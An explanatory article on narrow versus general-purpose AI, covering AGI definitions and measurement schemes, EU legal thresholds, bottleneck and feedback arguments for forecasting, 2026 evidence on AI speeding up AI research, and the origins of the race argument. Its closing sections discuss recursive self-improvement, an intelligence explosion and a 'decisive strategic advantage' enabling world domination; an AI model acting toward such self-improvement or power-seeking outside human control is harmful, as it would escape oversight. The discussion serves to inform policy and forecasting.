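# Narrow and general-purpose AI, and why the AI race is framed around general capability

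## What narrow and general-purpose AI are

Narrow artificial intelligence is software built for one task or a few related tasks, such as playing chess or checking spelling. General-purpose AI performs a wide range of tasks with the same model. For example, the model behind a chatbot can summarise a contract, write a computer program and describe a photograph. Most writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for AI that is far better than the best people across those tasks. Definitions of AGI differ a good deal, so a claim that it has arrived, or is decades away, means little until the speaker says which definition they mean.

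### Where the terms come from

AI researchers have hoped to build a general machine almost since the field began. In a 1959 report for the RAND Corporation, cited in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023), Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described a program that became known as the General Problem Solver. They separated its search method from the description of any particular problem, so that one procedure could in principle work on anything a person could state formally, though in practice it worked only on logic exercises and small puzzles.

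The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind". He contrasted it with the weaker view that a computer is a useful tool for studying minds. People now often use "weak AI" as a synonym for narrow AI, which is unfortunate because Searle's distinction concerns understanding, not breadth. A system could handle every office task and still have no mind in his sense. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set strong AI aside for the practical reason that scientists have no agreed method for determining whether a machine is conscious.

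*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), traces the term "AGI" to two separate origins. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel was editing. The book appeared in 2007, which probably explains why *Do we already have AGI?*, a spring 2026 essay by Benjamin Todd, gives that year and credits Goertzel. Goertzel's circle wanted a name that set their aim apart from the narrow systems of the day. The aim was not respectable. Goertzel told George Musser that "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines (*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, September 2026).

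### A narrow system: AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is a good example of a narrow system because its method is so general. Earlier chess engines were more obviously narrow. Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, searched an enormous tree of continuations and judged positions by adding up features that human experts had chosen and weighted, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used none of these features and gave their program only the rules.

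At its centre is a neural network, a layered mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, or weights. A board position s goes in and two things come out:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the weights, p lists a probability for each possible move, and v estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. To choose a move, the program combines the network with a search procedure that simulates continuations from the current position. The search favors moves that it has rarely tried, that the network rates as probable, and that lead to positions with a high v. The number of times the search visits each move gives a second, better set of probabilities, π, which the program uses to pick its move.

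Training begins with random weights and no human games. The program plays both sides, the rules settle the result z, and an optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second pulls the network's raw move probabilities towards those the search arrived at, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets. Training ran for 700,000 steps, and the team used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train the networks. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi champion program Elmo in under two hours. In matches of 100 games, it lost none to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

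*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a game program can be both general and strong. This is true of the algorithm, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each of the three games. The chess instance has inputs shaped for a chessboard and outputs that stand for chess moves, so it cannot take in a Go position or a sentence. To add a fourth game, engineers would have to write down its rules, encode its board and moves, and train a new instance from random weights. "Narrow" describes each trained system, even if the algorithm can be reused for many games.

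### How developers build a general-purpose model

A language model is also a neural network whose weights an optimiser adjusts step by step, but its training material and the form of its input and output are different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, describes the process in stages.

Developers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content. They then pre-train a neural network on this data. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and each error changes the network's weights slightly. Pre-training covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

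Post-training turns it into one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward the model for correctly solving problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and code. This stage most resembles AlphaZero's training, because a rule determines the score. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, improvement has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

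Finally, developers put the model inside a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. "Scaffolding" is software around the model that lets it plan and act. The model writes a command, and the scaffolding runs it in a browser or a code interpreter and returns the result as input for the next step. A model that works through many steps towards a goal in this way is an agent. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

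One set of weights can serve many uses partly because of the interface. Engineers fixed AlphaZero's task when they designed its inputs and outputs, whereas a user of a language model states the task in the input, and text can express a very large share of the tasks people care about. The other reason is what predicting text requires. In Musser's account, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google grants that a language model, like a chess engine, is trained on a single specific task. But he thinks the task is special, because predicting text well across all subjects requires a grasp of grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete". Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. This objection concerns how inefficiently the models learn and does not contradict their breadth.

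### Breadth, performance, learning and autonomy

Discussions of AGI tend to conflate four properties that can vary independently. Two of these are breadth, which is the number of different tasks a system can do, and performance, which is how well it does them. Musser points out that a pocket calculator is narrow but superhuman at arithmetic, while the first large language models were general but produced barely coherent text.

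The ability to learn new tasks is distinct from the range of tasks a system can already perform. AlphaZero went from random moves to championship-level chess in hours, but it learned only while engineers ran its training, and its weights stayed fixed afterwards. A language model can pick up an unfamiliar format from two or three examples in a prompt, but it ordinarily loses what it learned when the conversation ends unless the surrounding software stores it. Morris and colleagues count learning as a requirement for generality, arguing that no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. Legg and Marcus Hutter formally defined intelligence in terms of success across many environments, and François Chollet defined it in terms of efficiency in acquiring skills.

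Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing it, and Morris and colleagues treat it largely as a decision by designers and users. Their scale for it runs from "no AI" through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels workable, but people can still choose a lower one. A system can be highly autonomous and still narrow, like a fully self-driving car, or broad with little autonomy, like a chatbot that only answers questions. OpenAI's charter combines autonomy with breadth and performance when it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so a system could fail to meet the definition only because it lacks autonomy.

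### The "Levels of AGI" grid

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by breadth and performance. The columns separate narrow from general systems, and the rows compare a system's performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they compare a system's English writing only with that of fluent, literate people. The table shows some of their placements from the 2024 version of the paper.

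| Level of performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
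| 5. Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaZero, Stockfish, AlphaFold | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues renamed the fourth level "Exceptional" in a September 2025 revision. A general system is placed at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may perform well above it on some. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the "competent" level but were unreliable on mathematics and facts, so their overall level was "emerging".

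The paper doesn't specify how many tasks count as "most" or which tasks belong on the list, which limits its use in a dispute. Todd judged in spring 2026 that no system had reached "Competent AGI", citing weak points such as projects that last more than a couple of days and learning from long experience. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA also said it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

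The two columns are cruder than the five rows. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead set out graded levels of generality for agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that "narrow or general" treats a matter of degree as a binary. The problem appears in actual classifications. Morris and colleagues call the image generator DALL-E 2 narrow, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists its successor, DALL-E 3, as general-purpose AI. The same report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts biomolecular structures, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt it to several kinds of problem. Whether generating images counts as one task or many depends on how finely one divides tasks, which no property of the system determines.

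### A test of ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to set the list of tasks in advance. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on test scores. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, so a system that has mastered all of them scores 100%.

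| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zeros for memory storage are the most informative entries. Neither model could retain new information from experience, so developers compensated by feeding in very long inputs, such as a whole codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

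The total score can be misleading. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. By design, the test does not cover physical skills or make forecasts about jobs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that it also excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether performance in response to prompts is enough.

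The 57% score is also out of date. In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the score is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) reviewed the remaining gaps, and Khoja, a co-author of the test, forecast a 50% chance of a score of 95 or more by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

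In Google DeepMind's more recent proposal, Burnell and colleagues also name ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's monitoring of its own thinking), but they do not combine the scores into a single total. They would compare a system's performance on each faculty with that of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They think existing benchmarks cover the faculties too unevenly to do this reliably, and their paper shows profiles only for hypothetical systems.

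### The legal definition in the European Union

EU lawmakers needed a definition to decide which companies have which duties. Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can go into many downstream products (quoted in Open Future, 2025). The definition does not compare models with humans, and it exempts models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

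"Significant" is hard to enforce without a number, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give one. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions, since a model above the threshold may lack generality and one below it may be highly general. The Act's recitals had earlier used a billion parameters, or weights, as the sign of generality, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Further duties for "systemic risk" begin at 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the general-purpose threshold.

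Training compute appeals to regulators because companies can estimate it easily, but it is an input that is only loosely related to what a model can do. The threshold is also much easier to meet than the tests of AGI. GPT-4 is well above it, though it scored only 27% on the ten-ability test.

### Mixed cases

Some systems don't fit neatly into any of these schemes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of fine-tuning in which a general-purpose model is trained further on a large collection of radiological images. The result is a specialised product built on a general-purpose model. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column to the Levels of AGI grid for such cases. The column includes Med-Gemini, a medical version of Google's Gemini, and MedPrompt, a way of prompting GPT-4 to answer medical questions.

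EU regulators face the same puzzle when deciding whether a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes liable as a provider of one. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that it does only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A firm that adapts a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) to read scans would rarely use anywhere near that much compute.

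In the reverse arrangement, a general agent calls a narrow tool. For example, an agent asked for the best move in a chess position might pass the position to the chess engine Stockfish and report the reply. Even if the language model plays mediocre chess, the combined system plays at a superhuman level. Burnell and colleagues would attribute this ability to the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because companies often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may be hard to separate. They acknowledge the odd consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

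The effect can be large even without a narrow tool. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an agent in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark makers' standard testing software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI's setup preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

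## Why forecasters treat near-complete generality as the threshold

Forecasters can only put a date on an event that is defined well enough to recognise, so disputes over definitions also affect forecasts. The events they have chosen range from passing four modest tests to automating every job. Those that attract the most attention require an AI that can do nearly everything, at least within some large area of work. One reason is that a process speeds up only modestly while people still have to do part of it. Another is that an AI able to do AI research would speed up the development of its successors. These two arguments can support different thresholds, because AI research is a small share of all human work.

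### What the forecasts are about

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to exclude tasks where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury. Their pooled answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. This threshold is extremely demanding because falling short on a single task is enough to delay it.

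The researchers do not seem to have had a settled picture of this threshold, though. When Grace's team asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved to 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The survey is poor evidence about timing now because it dates from autumn 2023, but it is better evidence of how much the wording of a threshold matters.

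"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than by a list of tasks. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately left room for systems that lack many human abilities. His colleague Ajeya Cotra made the idea more measurable in a 2020 draft report by defining it as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. This definition does not require any generality, but the bottleneck argument below suggests that a system would struggle to have such an effect without being very general.

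Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have set a much lower threshold in their question about "weakly general" AI. A single system must pass a text-based Turing test, score 90% on sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The rules exclude a bundle of four narrow programs, because the system has to be integrated enough to explain its exam answers or describe what it is doing in the game. This threshold tests breadth at a low level of performance, so a system could meet it without replacing any workers.

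The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines a series of AI milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls an AI an "Automated Coder" if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes as the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

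A hiring decision is a good test in that it covers the whole job, including the parts no benchmark measures. But it is hard for outsiders to observe, so the forecasters need a measurable substitute. They first used the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This is the length of coding task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But Lifland and colleagues could not say what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. They now prefer to estimate how many times as fast a company's engineers work with AI, subtract one, and extrapolate from the time this remainder takes to double. If engineers were 1.5 times as fast today and the remainder of 0.5 doubled every six months, they would be twice as fast in six months and three times as fast in a year.

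### The bottleneck argument

Suppose a project takes ten weeks and AI can take over nine of them. Even if AI does its part instantly, the last week remains, and the project finishes ten times as fast and no faster. More generally, let f be the share of the work that AI automates, measured by the time it used to take, and let s be how many times faster that share now runs. The project then takes (1 − f) + f/s of its old duration, so

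total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel processors in 1967.

| Share automated (f) | Automated part runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |

If automated work takes no time, automating the first 90% of a project makes it ten times faster. Automating the next nine percentage points makes it ten times faster again, and automating the last one removes any limit on the speed-up. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last part of the work, which is the main reason for treating near-complete coverage as the event to forecast. The gain also depends on how fast the automated part runs. If it runs only ten times faster than human work,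 a ten-week project with 90% coverage still takes 0.9 weeks of automated work and one week of human work, a speed-up of just 5.3. Going to 99% raises the speed-up only to 9.2.

The same arithmetic explains some disappointing results in software. The blogger Philipp Dubach estimates that writing code makes up 25–35% of software development. If f is 30%, doubling the speed of coding makes development 1.18 times as fast overall, and instant coding would make it 1.43 times as fast. In figures Dubach collected, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but they spent 91% more time on review, which had become the next bottleneck.

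It is hard to measure f, and people often confuse it with the share of output that a machine produces. AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Human developers review that code, and someone has to decide what it should do. That time isn't automated, so f for the whole job is well below 75%.

The formula also assumes that no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Real organisations can substitute some tasks for others. If code costs almost nothing, a team can write ten versions and test them all instead of thinking hard about which to write. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, no substitution is possible. When σ is between 0 and 1, some substitution is possible, but the tasks still complement one another, so a scarce task limits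 how much the others add to output.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this into a model of the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Suppose that the automated tasks become free and that all the workers move into the remaining ones. With other technology unchanged and σ below 1, their production function implies that output can rise by at most a factor of

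(1 / (1 − f))^(1 / (1 − σ))

At σ = 0 this reduces to the unlimited-speed case in the table. At σ = 0.5, automating 90% of tasks gives a ceiling of 100, and automating 99% gives 10,000. The ceiling grows without limit as σ approaches 1, so the bottleneck argument depends on σ being low. Aghion, Jones and Jones find support for a low value in economic history. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive but shrank as a share of the economy, and overall growth came to depend on activities that are hard to improve.

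Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later estimated how large this slowdown would be in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which models automation spreading through the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates, but by 2040 output is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 only 19% higher. They attribute the slow pace largely to "weak links", the tasks that slowly improving humans still perform.

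That result depends on calibrating the model to past automation, in which machines took over tasks a few at a time. An AI that could take over nearly all the remaining tasks within a few years would break the pattern, even allowing for slow adoption. So Jones and Tonetti's model is a good guide to the effects of very capable but incomplete AI, but a much weaker one to the effects of complete AI.

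### The feedback argument

The mathematician I. J. Good observed in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The modern argument focuses on AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) explains that some economic models predict that automating this research would compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. A developer that automated AI research a few months before its rivals might then pull far ahead. The argument therefore comes up in discussions of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over everyone else.

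A loop in which AI improves its successors can slow down, because the easy improvements are found first and each new one takes more effort. Suppose the stock of chips stays fixed, AI does all the research, and software twice as efficient supports twice as much research. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 30% less time than the one before, and progress speeds up until something else limits it. If r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing even though no human is holding it back. Forecasters call the accelerating case a "software-only singularity", and it requires r to be above 1.

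Bottlenecks also apply when AI is used to speed up AI research. If AI does 90% of the research and people do the rest, the people set the pace. This is why the AI Futures Project places the turning point at an AI that can fully replace the human researchers, rather than at a very useful assistant.

### The pivotal ability may be fairly narrow

Combining the two arguments changes which abilities matter. Someone concerned with the output of the whole economy has to wait until AI can do nearly all the tasks in it, but the feedback loop requires only that AI can do nearly all the tasks in AI research, such as writing code, designing experiments, interpreting results and deciding which ideas deserve scarce computing time. An AI could therefore meet the definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher while failing at most human jobs, including nursing and plumbing, and its successors could fill in the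 gaps later.

*AI 2027* follows this order, going from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a single year (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Generality is a product of the loop. On this view, a forecaster could predict the date of high-level machine intelligence correctly and still focus on the wrong event, because the decisive step would have happened earlier, inside a few companies.

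The ability that matters here, doing AI research, may be narrow even if the only known way to produce it is to train a broad model. The systems now doing this research are general-purpose models running as agents. Nobody has built an AI researcher the way DeepMind built AlphaZero, from random weights and for that purpose alone.

AI research is also much less uniform than chess. The AI Futures Project's own model separates the automation of coding from the automation of "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running. Code can be tested within minutes, but a choice of research direction may take months to evaluate, so an AI that is good at coding may not develop good taste. The later step to full generality is uncertain too. Even a superb AI researcher would need data and feedback from medicine or law to build a system that was good at them, and some of that feedback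 arrives slowly however clever the researcher is.

### The evidence from 2026

In January 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University published *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop about automating AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues describe a basic disagreement about what was happening at the leading companies. Some observers saw the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was on its way, while others saw it as a mundane extension of the software that researchers already used.

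The measurements available at the time could support either reading. In an early 2025 trial, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the gain could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment because of selection effects.

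*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics. It attributed this to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. A new training method can produce an acceleration without any feedback loop, so this result provides little evidence about research automation. That spring, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

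Stronger evidence came in November from inside Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

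Both numbers are less certain than they look. The speed-up is a change in the slope of a capability index, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and it applies to well-specified tasks, which may not represent messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

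Anthropic's own estimate was similar, though, and the company had some reason to be cautious about it. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. In an unpublished version of that document, the company's central estimate was only slightly less than a doubling, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

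This changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. Lifland and colleagues translated METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone, which roughly corresponds to attributing 80% of the gain to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. At that time Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all of them expect one in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

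They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress without further acceleration gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speedup that employees report from AI gives mid-2028. Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated point to late 2027. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it would be if the methods were independent, because several of them rely on evidence from the same company. If METR has misread Anthropic's index, many of the dates would shift together.

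The group's record helps somewhat in judging the new forecast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and a preliminary analysis in July raised this to about 75%, so their forecast had been modestly too fast. Most other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This record doesn't show that a 2027 date is right, but it is a reason not to dismiss one on the grounds that forecasters always exaggerate.

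In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report adds that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. AI writes a large share of new code at Google, but this is consistent with the report because writing code is only one part of research. If coding were 20% of the work and AI did all of it instantly, the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.25 times.

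Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) describes AI helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, but notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement loop runs by itself.

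The two statements conflict less than the headlines suggest. AI can help with many steps of research while the slowest steps still set the overall pace, and "recursive self-improvement" in this loose sense covers any use of AI in building AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have seen a real change since October. But he was speaking in an interview and gave no figure, while the October finding comes from a formal risk assessment. The finding therefore deserves more weight until Google publishes a new assessment.

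### Do computing power and experiments limit the loop?

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests of large models use scarce chips for days or weeks. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. If experiments are the task in the formula that stays slow, automating everything else yields a limited speed-up, however good the AI becomes.

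Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies this objection to METR's estimate. He uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Here labour includes both people and AI, and research compute means the chips that run experiments. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. Tadepalli argues that counting this extra compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, and that this conclusion does not depend on the particular equation.

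METR considered one form of this objection. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But training compute is what a company uses to produce a model, and Tadepalli is concerned with the compute it uses to try out ideas beforehand, so his point still stands. The equation also shows why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With research compute fixed, accelerating progress that much would take about 2.6 times as much labour.

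Those who expect the loop to accelerate reply that better researchers need fewer experiments and so get more out of each chip. They choose more promising experiments, test ideas on small models first, catch bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. These forecasters can also cite METR, which observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica limits that conclusion to the next year. The finding is reasonable evidence about the near future, but it can't show what happens when AI does ten or a hundred times as much of the research as people do, because no company has reached that point.

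The disagreement again depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between thinking and experiments. Greenblatt's equation sets σ at 1, so enough labour can always compensate for a shortage of chips, though the amount needed may be very large. With a lower σ, a fixed stock of chips would limit progress however much labour was added. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of leading AI companies. Labour and compute were good substitutes in one version of their analysis, but almost perfect complements when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. Existing data therefore do not settle whether automated research would keep accelerating or be held back by a shortage of chips. Tadepalli argues that if experiments hold back progress, governments that want to slow it should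 restrict the compute that companies use for research.

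## Why governments and companies are said to be racing for general capability

If AI can speed up its own development as some forecasters expect, being first matters a great deal. Strategists have built on this idea for decades, and it has gone from a mathematician's speculations to formal advice to the US Congress. They argue that the first country or company with a sufficiently general AI could gain power over everyone else, so anyone with a chance of being first has to race. The argument rests on three claims: a general system combines civil and military abilities, its owner can copy it to replace scarce experts in any field, and a lead in developing it may compound. None of these claims holds for a narrow system such as a chess engine, and the evidence for them is uneven.

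### How the argument developed

I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent" machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good wrote about humanity as a whole and did not discuss which country would own the machine.

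In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether the leading AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over its rivals, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. His answer depended on how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took. If it took hours or days, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had begun, but if it took decades, several projects would probably stay close together.

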